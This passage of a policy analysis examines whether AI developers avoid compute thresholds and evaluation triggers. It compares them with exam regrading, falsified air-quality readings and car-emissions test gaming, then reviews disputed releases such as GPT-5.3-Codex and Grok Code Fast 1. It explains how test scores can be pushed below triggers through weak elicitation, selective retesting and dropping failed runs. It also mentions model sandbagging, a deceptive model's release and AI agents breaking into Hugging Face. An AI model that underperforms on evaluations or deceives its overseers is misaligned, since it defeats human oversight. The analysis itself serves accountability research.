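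A larger sample would help, and forecasters expect the number of models above both lines to grow quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario for 2030 and 528 in its aggressive one. It counts a model as notable if it is state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically significant. Epoch AI started from the expected size of the largest training run each year and assumed that other models would be spread below it much as they have been since 2010. It did not account for developers changing their plans because of a threshold.

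Another extrapolation of current trends puts between 103 and 306 released models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. These totals are cumulative, so the difference between the medians suggests that about 84 models will lie between the two lines. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 18 will fall between 1 and 1.63 times the European line of 10^25. That is about three a year since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, so most of the growth will be too far above the line to help a bunching test.

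Researchers may also know less about models near the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP as the largest models grow. Epoch AI warns that its projections cover only a fraction of models far below the largest. In May 2025, at least 324 models were likely above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them qualified as notable. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they will reach more than 1,000 times the European threshold within two years.

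The sample for the 10^23 line is already much larger, but that line is not binding, so developers have less reason to stop just below it. Clustering there would also be hard to distinguish from clustering caused by a preference for models of about a billion parameters.

### Other reasons for low compute

Clustering just below a legal line would not by itself show that developers were avoiding the rules, because budgets and chip supply also limit training compute. A training run at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI, and a company's budget may happen to run out near the line. Six of the 14 models in the table come from Chinese developers, whose access to the best American chips has been restricted since 2022. For them, a total near 10^25 may reflect the chips they could get.

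Chip supply also limits the largest companies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* discusses why few companies, if any, have attempted runs of 10^27 FLOP. Such a run would tie up a company's chips for months, and most companies would have to connect data centres in different places, which is less efficient. Researchers have also found ways to get more from limited compute, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have given developers another way to improve results.

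OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. The EU duties also began to apply in August, but the timing alone is not good evidence that they caused the drop. Using less compute reduces a developer's duties only if the total falls below a threshold. On the estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 would have had to use less than about a sixth as much to fall below the European line. No American law in force that August used the 10^26 line.

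A low total for one model also does not mean that its developer is hiding compute elsewhere, because a company can spend far more on compute than a 10^25 run costs and still release only models below the line. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared research spending at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the estimated cost of the final runs for models they released about three months later, and found that most of the spending went on other work. This pattern also makes avoidance harder to spot, because a developer that records part of a final run as research adds little to an already large research bill.

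Rounding can also create clusters. Inflection announced 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and a developer that reports "about 10^25" may have used somewhat more or less.

### The data a test would need

A useful test would need data on every model trained with, say, 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, including those below the line and those never released in the EU. The compute totals would have to be accurate to within a few per cent and calculated under the legal rules, with separate figures for pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Researchers could use the separate figures to test whether developers were relabelling compute to stay below the line. If they were, models just below it might show unusually large amounts of uncounted compute, as Chinese firms near the research cutoff reported unusually low administrative costs.

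Researchers would also need the date and planned size of each run, and cloud companies' records to check the totals.

The public database already has fields for much of this information. In the DataHub copy of March 2026, they cover upper and lower bounds on training compute, the estimation method, chip-hours, the cloud vendor, and the compute used for post-training and synthetic data. But the institute can fill them accurately only if developers publish the figures, and no field records the planned size of a run.

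The European Commission is better placed to collect the figures. It can require providers of general-purpose models to produce documentation showing that they comply with the EU AI Act, and fine them for incorrect or misleading answers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

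As Mondaq describes them, neither set focused on training compute. The Commission could use the same power to ask providers below 10^25 for their compute totals. Some open-source providers would have less to hand over, because they are exempt from several documentation duties below the systemic-risk line. But they often publish their models' size and training data, so outsiders can calculate at least the pretraining compute.

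## Test results near a cutoff, in other fields and in AI evaluations

An evaluation trigger depends on a test that the developer usually runs on its own model. The developer has a stake in the result, as French firms did when they declared their own headcount, and it releases too few models for outsiders to look for a pattern near its triggers. There is much more data on New York schools, Chinese cities and European carmakers, which have all helped measure their own performance. Economists have worked out how far their results were from what an impartial measurement would probably have found.

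### New York exam scores

High school students in New York State need 65 points out of 100 on the Regents Examinations in five core subjects to earn a standard diploma. For years, teachers at each student's own school graded these exams, including the essays and other open questions. In maths and science, the state required any exam that first scored between 60 and 64 to be graded again.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied about 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They used the bunching estimator and left out scores around the cutoffs at 65 and 55, the latter of which was enough for a lower diploma in the earlier years. Most bunching studies have to infer the width of this omitted range from the data, but here the grading rules determined it. For the cutoff at 65, the range ran from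 60, the lowest score that schools had to regrade in maths and science, to the highest score that a failing exam in the regrading range could reach with one extra point on an open question. On the English exam, one extra essay point typically raised the final score by four, for example from 63 to 67.

Too few exams scored just below the cutoffs and too many scored on or just above them. The researchers estimate that teachers raised about 44 per cent of the scores within reach of a cutoff, or about 6 per cent of all exams.

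Regrading can also correct honest mistakes, but honest corrections would lower some scores as well as raise others, and they would not stop at the pass mark. In maths and science, almost all the surplus exams scored exactly 55 or 65. A teacher who rechecks only failing exams, and stops once the student passes, may be able to defend every added point and still distort the results. Dee and colleagues regard this as manipulation.

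The teachers had little to gain personally. They raised 60 per cent of near misses in 2001 and 2002, before federal and city programmes began to judge schools by these exams, and 42 per cent from 2008 to 2010, when both programmes were running. In an experiment that paid some schools bonuses based partly on exam results, teachers at those schools raised slightly fewer scores than teachers at the other schools. How often a department raised scores in one period strongly predicted how often it did so in the next if the same teachers stayed, but hardly predicted it if all of them had left. The researchers conclude that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. An evaluator who sincerely believes that a model is harmless could likewise lean towards a convenient result without any financial motive.

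Teachers also lifted more scores in English and social studies, where essays count for more, than in maths and science. A June 2001 chemistry exam had only multiple-choice questions, and its score distribution was still discontinuous at the cutoffs, but much less so than in similar exams.

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the scores, and that May the state ordered schools to stop regrading. The city then tried central grading, in which teachers from other schools graded the exams. It included 164 of the city's 330 high schools in June 2012 and all of them in 2013.

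| June exams | Rule | Near misses lifted over 65, pilot schools | Near misses lifted over 65, other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school grades and regrades | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school grades, no regrading | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central grading everywhere | About zero | About zero |

The ban on regrading removed about four-fifths of the manipulation, and central grading removed the rest. Because no school had central grading without the ban, nobody knows whether central grading alone would have been enough.

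Lifting a score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10. After the reforms, most of the students who narrowly failed took the exam again, and some did much better the second time.

### Chinese "blue sky" days

From 2000, China's main cities had to publish a daily air pollution index, and the government called any day with an index of 100 or less a "blue sky day". According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, a city needed 80 per cent blue sky days a year to qualify for a national environmental award from 2003, and 85 per cent from 2007. The days also counted in a yearly ranking of cities that could affect officials' promotions. For a city with between 30 and 85 per cent blue sky days, each extra one added about a tenth of a point to an air quality score out of 20. A day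 at 101 did not count, and cities reported their own readings.

In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) used confidential daily pollution data for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They applied the economist McCrary's test, which estimates how common readings are immediately on each side of a cutoff and checks for a sudden break. They tested measured pollution instead of the index because the index's conversion rate changes at some levels. For sulphur dioxide, that change would produce a break in the index at 100 even if every city reported honestly.

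In the main version of the test, 61 of 111 cities had a suspicious break in their readings of PM10, the small airborne particles that caused most of the days over 100. Chance alone would have produced about six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. Ghanem and Zhang found no evidence of such breaks for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely pushed a day over the limit. Suspicious readings were more common on days with little wind and good visibility, when pollution did not blow away but residents were less likely to doubt a favourable figure.

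Some cities also took real action to reach their yearly target by temporarily closing factories or restricting fuels. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this would move many days below the cutoff without causing a sharp break there, because cities can't control the weather and so can't reliably get a day's reading just under it. But they call their evidence suggestive, since the argument assumes that honest readings vary smoothly.

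The same reasoning applies to AI tests. A developer can stop a training run at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP, so if many models fall just below a compute threshold, their reported compute could be accurate. But developers can't train a model to score exactly 49 per cent on a set of new tasks. If many models scored just under their triggers, the more likely cause would be how developers ran the tests or interpreted the results.

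Cities could lower their reported PM10 without inventing numbers. A daily average for PM10 was valid with only 12 hours of monitoring, compared with 18 for the gases, so a city could drop its worst hours and blame faulty equipment. An evaluator could similarly exclude failed runs as technical errors if nobody else sees those runs.

Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimate that manipulation accounted for between 4 and 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue sky days, depending on the year. *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012* compares the official readings with similar data from the American embassy's own monitor in Beijing and finds the excess just below the cutoff only in the official readings. Researchers disagree about whether all misreporting stopped in 2012.

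The central government then removed measurement from local control by introducing monitors that reported automatically. In *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found that reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent as soon as a city's monitoring became automatic, and stayed higher. Readings rose overall, not only near 100. Ghanem and Zhang point out that a test for breaks at a cutoff would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading.

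Local officials could still interfere with the equipment. Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016) reports that in late 2016 China made it a crime to tamper with the monitors, including by putting filters on them. At about the same time, the central government chose six private firms to maintain roughly 1,500 monitoring stations. In the city of Linfen, people blocked the monitors' air inlets and sprayed water on the sensors, which cut some readings by 30 to 50 per cent. Police detained 16 people, including staff of both the environment bureau and the private firm, according to Yang's slides *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (2026), which discuss a study by Fisman, Wang and Ye.

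That study found that, after the reform, local governments gave a disproportionate share of their own contracts to whichever firm ran the monitors in their city. After they did, readings on the ground fell but satellite measurements did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate that this undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's gains in those cities.

Yang doubts that the contracts prove collusion. A city might hire the firm it already deals with because that is easier or cheaper. If polluters moved a few kilometres away from a monitor, its readings would fall, but satellite readings averaged over 10 kilometres would not change. Even if the study is right, a city must now award a contract to tamper with readings, which it did not have to do before. The firm is in a similar position to an outside AI evaluator whose next contract or access to models depends on the developer it is testing.

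### European car emissions

Since 2009, EU law has limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells. If carmakers had not changed their cars, they would have faced an average fine of 1,250 euros per car. Each model's official emissions figure came from a laboratory test that carmakers paid outside facilities to run. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared these figures with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers bought over twelve years.

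For cars built before 2007, the year the EU announced the limits, the gap between fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road was small and fairly stable. It then grew quickly, and real consumption of 2014 models averaged more than 50 per cent above the official figure. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the apparent improvement since the announcement was false. The same test had already been the basis for consumer information and for limits on other pollutants for about a decade without such a gap.

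The testing rules let carmakers remove optional equipment to make a car lighter, tape over the seams in its body, take off the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. Carmakers could also tune an engine to do well at the speeds used in the test.

These data show a widening gap rather than clustering at a cutoff, because the limit applies to a manufacturer's average, not to each car. Outsiders therefore could not have found the problem by looking for clusters in the official figures, and needed a separate record of what cars did on the road. The equivalent for AI models would be evidence from use after release that a model can do things its tests suggested it could not.

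A new laboratory test, introduced in 2017, narrowed the gap between cars' official and actual emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, found that cars approved under the old test in 2018 emitted 33 per cent more than their official figures, while those approved under the new one emitted 8 per cent more. The gap then began to grow again.

Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records their fuel use. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) used these records in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* and found that the gap for petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids, rose from 18 per cent for cars registered in 2021 to 19 per cent for those registered in 2023. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because drivers use the battery much less than the test assumes. Official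 average emissions for all new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15 per cent.

National authorities must now also test cars already in use. They must report any of what the European Commission calls "artificial strategies" that they find, and the Commission takes these into account when it calculates the manufacturer's average.

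### Discretion in an AI evaluation

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities makes more choices than a New York teacher or a Chinese city did. The company in the earlier example promised to restrict access to any model that solves half the tasks in a set of hacking exercises. It chooses the exercises, and including more of the hardest ones lowers the score. It decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's ability, for example by trying different prompts or training the model on similar problems. It also chooses the scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and check its own work. A model that can only write one reply will solve fewer exercises than the same model with a working computer.

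The number of attempts matters as much. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of solving any given exercise on each attempt. With one attempt per exercise, it scores about 20 per cent, well below the trigger. If the company counts an exercise as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent, well above the trigger. The right count depends on the threat, because a criminal who can try a hundred times without being caught needs only one success, while someone with one chance needs a reliable model.

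New York's teachers had to add points to get the result they wanted, but a developer wants a low score and can get one by doing less work. It can try fewer prompts, skip the extra training or build simpler scaffolding, all of which saves money and leaves little evidence. Researchers have also shown that developers can make models underperform on tests, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

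Selective repetition works much as regrading did. Suppose a model's true success rate is 55 per cent, above the 50 per cent trigger, and each test uses 100 exercises. By chance, the model scores below 50 in about 13 per cent of tests. If the company accepts the first score below 50 and otherwise retests with new exercises, up to five tests in all, it gets a score below the trigger about half the time. Each test may be fair, and the company may have a plausible reason for each repeat.

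### A confidence interval that crosses the line

Even a single careful test leaves room for interpretation. Suppose the model solves 44 of 100 exercises. These are a sample of all the exercises the company could have used, so another sample would probably give a slightly different score. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the company repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate. A common approximation, with p as the share solved and n as the number of exercises, is:

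p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 44 out of 100 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 44 per cent plus or minus 9.7 points, or about 34 to 54 per cent. The 50 per cent trigger lies inside this interval, so the result doesn't show whether the model has reached it.

The company could compare the score directly with the cutoff and conclude that 44 is less than 50. It could add the safeguards because the test does not rule out a rate of 50 per cent. Or it could carry on as before because the test does not prove a rate above 50 per cent. The table shows how many solved exercises set off the trigger under each reading.

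| Exercises in the test | Trigger unless the test rules out 50 per cent | Trigger if the score is at least 50 per cent | Trigger only if the test proves more than 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 (32%) | 13 (52%) | 18 (72%) |
| 100 | 41 (41%) | 50 (50%) | 60 (60%) |
| 400 | 181 (45%) | 200 (50%) | 220 (55%) |

A company that says only that it will act at 50 per cent therefore leaves open whether a test of 100 exercises triggers safeguards at 41 or at 60. The choice of reading also affects whether the company has reason to test thoroughly. If the company must show that the model is below 50 per cent, a larger test helps it, because a model that really solves 44 per cent would pass a test of 400 exercises but not one of 100. If someone must prove that the model is above 50 per cent, a small test helps the company, because the model could solve 17 of 25 exercises without triggering safeguards.

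The formula also assumes that the exercises are independent and resemble the tasks that matter in practice. If several exercises depend on the same skill, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The interval doesn't account for weak prompts or poor scaffolding, which push every score in the same direction.

### Developers that applied the stricter level

Developers have sometimes chosen the cautious reading. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a weapons-acquisition uplift trial, in which some people plan how to obtain a biological weapon with the model's help, others plan without it, and graders compare the plans. The result was below Anthropic's stated level of concern, but the company released the model under its stricter safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This reading of the evidence corresponds to the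 table's column for ruling out 50 per cent.

OpenAI has made similar decisions under its Preparedness Framework, whose upper levels are High and Critical. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, and a dispute followed over whether it had applied the safeguards required at that level. Reuters reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

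These cases suggest that developers don't always steer borderline results below the threshold. Both companies had uncertain evidence and could have defended the less strict classification, but chose the stricter one. The pause at OpenAI also shows that this choice could disadvantage a developer before a model reached any customer.

But each company had written its own levels and decided what would happen when a model reached them, and all three models still went on sale. OpenAI began offering Astra to selected customers two days after classifying it as Critical, though it limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In the earlier notch model, a developer has little reason to stop short of a line when the burden of crossing it is small compared with the value of the AI model, and a developer that designs its own duties can keep that burden small. These decisions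 are therefore weak evidence of how the same companies would read a borderline result if crossing the line meant they could not sell the model. A company may also benefit from a high classification, since customers may see it as a sign that the model is unusually capable.

The public cases are also a selected group. Developers have good reason to announce that they applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, but no reason to announce that they treated a borderline score as a pass. In New York, researchers could count every exam, including those that teachers had raised to a passing score. Nobody outside the AI companies has a comparable record of which tests the companies ran, repeated or left out.

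## Case reports of AI releases described as outside a trigger

Outsiders can't see every test a developer runs, but they can read how it describes a release. Many safety commitments cover only certain kinds of model, such as a "frontier" model or one that is "notably more capable" than the last. A developer that describes its model as something else may have to do less testing or publish fewer reports. Changing the description without changing the model would be a reporting response, like a French firm declaring 49 employees when it has 50.

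The table sorts the best-known cases by strength into documented disputes, arguable readings and ordinary release decisions. In a documented dispute, the developer and its critics disagree about the wording of a published commitment. An arguable reading has some basis, but critics have good reason to reject it. In an ordinary release decision, either the description removed no duty or the model plainly fell below the trigger. None of the cases proves that a developer chose its words to avoid a duty.

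| Release | Developer's description | Duty at stake | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity, but without long-range autonomy | Safeguards against misalignment | Documented dispute |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 | Assessed under a different framework | Published risk tiers | Documented dispute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Experimental | Published safety report | Arguable reading |
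| Gemini 3 Deep Think update, February 2026 | A mode of an older model | New risk evaluations | Arguable reading |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | A coding model | Ban on releasing models that lie too often | Arguable reading |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Not a frontier model | Published safety report | Arguable reading |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Not a frontier model | None that OpenAI skipped | Ordinary release decision |
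| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Not notably more capable | Full reassessment | Ordinary release decision |

### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI released it without the safeguards this level required against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and OpenAI could be fined up to $1 million per violation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the case as a possible first test of the law.

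OpenAI answered that the critics had misread the framework. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that readers could take it to require the safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The company said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when that ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that the model lacked this autonomy.

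OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model would need to work alone for a long time to carry out the sabotage that the card describes, but it is weaker as a reading of the text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered these safeguards, so the critics' reading predates this release. That same month, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a research category, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. Ten months later it still had no robust test or threshold and relied on expert judgement and substitutes such as the TerminalBench benchmark. OpenAI's reading therefore made the duty depend on an ability that the company could not measure well.

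OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only by reviewing it afterwards. It wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI probably did not meet it, so the dispute is about what the framework's wording means.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, found the documents unambiguous and objected that OpenAI had not updated its plan before the release. SB 53 would have allowed an update. A court might still find that the framework contained few commitments OpenAI could have broken. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) distinguished the actions the text requires from those it only allows or encourages, and concluded that it guarantees no mitigation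 practices.

Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach. The office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Which framework counts

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged that this omission broke the law.

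OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments of these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. For hacking and weapons, the missing tiers may be mostly a difference in labels. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control. The framework may also have no equivalent for harmful manipulation, since OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of it in April 2025.

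Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. Keeping detailed promises out of the legal document limits what the state can enforce. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, so both accounts come from the same critics.

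### Experimental versions, coding models and older models

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House to publish reports on significant new public releases. The promise covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, so whether a report was due could depend on what counted as the frontier.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a safety report. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had boasted that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and that critics saw the release as breaking the White House promise and another made at an international summit. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, reports that Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental". Anyone could use the model for free, which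 Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* described at the time as "a rather widespread release".

Google published the card on 16 April, three weeks after the launch. Fortune reported that it was six pages long, that a governance expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager", and that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google also promised reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The same paragraph in the version dated 9 May omits that promise.

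British lawmakers complained of a breach of trust that August. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model, Fortune reported.

Google's defence works only if an experimental version open to everyone was not yet a public release, which is hard to accept given the ordinary meaning of the words. But a preview can serve a real purpose, and Google did publish a card within weeks. In May, it also held back a stronger version, 2.5 Pro Deep Think, for further safety evaluations because it was "defining the frontier", according to Google's *Gemini 2.5*, which shows that Google could delay a release when it chose to.

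Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". After a February 2026 update, the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. It later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing is consistent with this, but a reasoning mode can also score much higher than its underlying model by using more compute on each answer.

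Gallagher also describes a case at xAI, whose August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. If xAI set the limit because it was worried about models deceiving the people overseeing them, it would be strange to exempt a coding model that carries out tasks by itself.

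xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it counts as just under the limit, as she says, only if it is the share of lies. No other case here comes so close to the pattern of a score just below an evaluation trigger. A single score is no evidence of bunching, though, and another sample of questions might have put the model above 50.

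OpenAI gave no such technical reason when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025. A spokesperson said that it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, so the White House promise probably did not cover GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 beat some existing models at programming, and OpenAI planned to replace GPT-4.5 with it, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.1, its "smartest model for complex tasks"*. Some customers would therefore move from a model with a system card to one without.

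### GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1

Two months earlier, in the system card of 27 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) had also written that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", although it was the company's largest language model. OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.5 performed below the company's reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article, pointed out that the updated card no longer contained that statement.

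The deletion looks odd, but the description did not spare OpenAI any work. The original card reports dangerous-capability tests during training and on the finished model, and an overall rating of medium risk. The evaluation group METR had access to an earlier version for seven days, and Apollo Research tested for scheming. The phrase also could not have changed the model's position under the EU AI Act, because Epoch AI estimates that the model's training compute was more than six times the threshold.

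Claude Opus 4.1 is a clearer example of a rule working as its developer wrote it. Anthropic's policy required a full reassessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) defines this as either a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute (a measure that also counts better training methods) on automated tests in risky fields, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic had assessed Claude Opus 4 about three months earlier and judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition.

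Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, but skipped trials with human participants, expert red-teaming and new tests by government partners. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4. It also solved an average of 18.4 of 42 difficult programming problems, or about 44 per cent, where Anthropic's threshold was 50. By the earlier formula, the confidence interval runs from about 29 to 59 per cent, so the test could not rule out a rate above the threshold. Anthropic kept Opus 4.1 under the same precautionary safeguards as Opus 4.

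Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, accepted that a developer needs some threshold, since otherwise every tiny update would require a full round of tests. A series of small releases raises the question of which model to measure from, as do repeated modifications under the EU's one-third rule. Anthropic's wording measures from the last fully assessed model, so two consecutive releases that each double the effective compute would trigger a reassessment, as long as an abridged test does not reset the baseline.

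In 2026, after running evaluations, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. This comparison measures new ability, but a weaker model can still add risk if it reaches many more people.

### Models used only in-house

A developer can also keep its model in-house, so that there is no release to describe. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. Whether they also cover internal models became a pressing question after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume such models fall outside the Act.

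The Act's preamble exempts a provider's own model only if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If a developer runs a chatbot in the EU and uses an unreleased model to screen every answer before the customer sees it, the exemption fails because that model is essential to the service. If staff use the same model only to summarise meetings, the exemption probably holds.

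A model that helps build its successor falls between these examples. It may be essential to a future product, but that product doesn't exist yet, and the Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. A developer could plausibly describe months of heavy internal use as research. Whether that reading is correct will matter more as developers use unreleased models for more of their research.

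California's law makes this description harder to justify, because a company already counts as a frontier developer when it starts the training run. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

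Company frameworks can also cover internal models. After the Hugging Face attack, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity, a level that calls for safeguards before development continues. OpenAI first gave a model that rating in September.

### What a case report can establish

A case report can establish what a developer promised, how it labeled a model, and the order of events. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the order counts against OpenAI, because it published its narrower reading of its framework together with the model that the reading exempted. But a case report cannot show whether OpenAI would have added the safeguards, delayed the release or rewritten the framework if the framework had been clearer.

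These reports also cannot show how often developers describe releases as outside a trigger. The Midas Project, which looks for broken commitments, raised or tracked four of the eight cases in the table. Critics have little reason to write about a small update that a developer correctly calls small. They also need a published promise to compare with a release, so a company that promises or explains little attracts fewer complaints of this kind. OpenAI's critics could quote its admission of ambiguity only because OpenAI had published it in a system card.

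The best evidence of motive comes from an insider, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky said the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing some thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. He added that he did not believe the company had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

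## How well each threshold design resists avoidance

Any rule with a cutoff creates pressure like that Karnofsky described, but lawmakers can change how much a developer gains by giving in to it. A developer close to a threshold can train a smaller model, count its compute more narrowly, split the work between several models or companies, relabel the model as something outside the rule, or choose tests that produce a low score. Most design features block only some of these responses, and they can also make the law less certain, catch harmless cases or take up officials' time.

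### Presumptions and designation

A developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP cannot be sure of escaping the duties, because the Commission can also designate smaller models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. No official in California, New York or Illinois has a similar power over models below 10^26 FLOP.

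Designation can cover a developer that really did train a smaller model or that distilled a large model into a small one. It works less well for the paired models in the earlier example, because the Commission would have to show that one of them alone matched the most advanced models in capabilities or impact. The Commission's best argument might be the number of business users.

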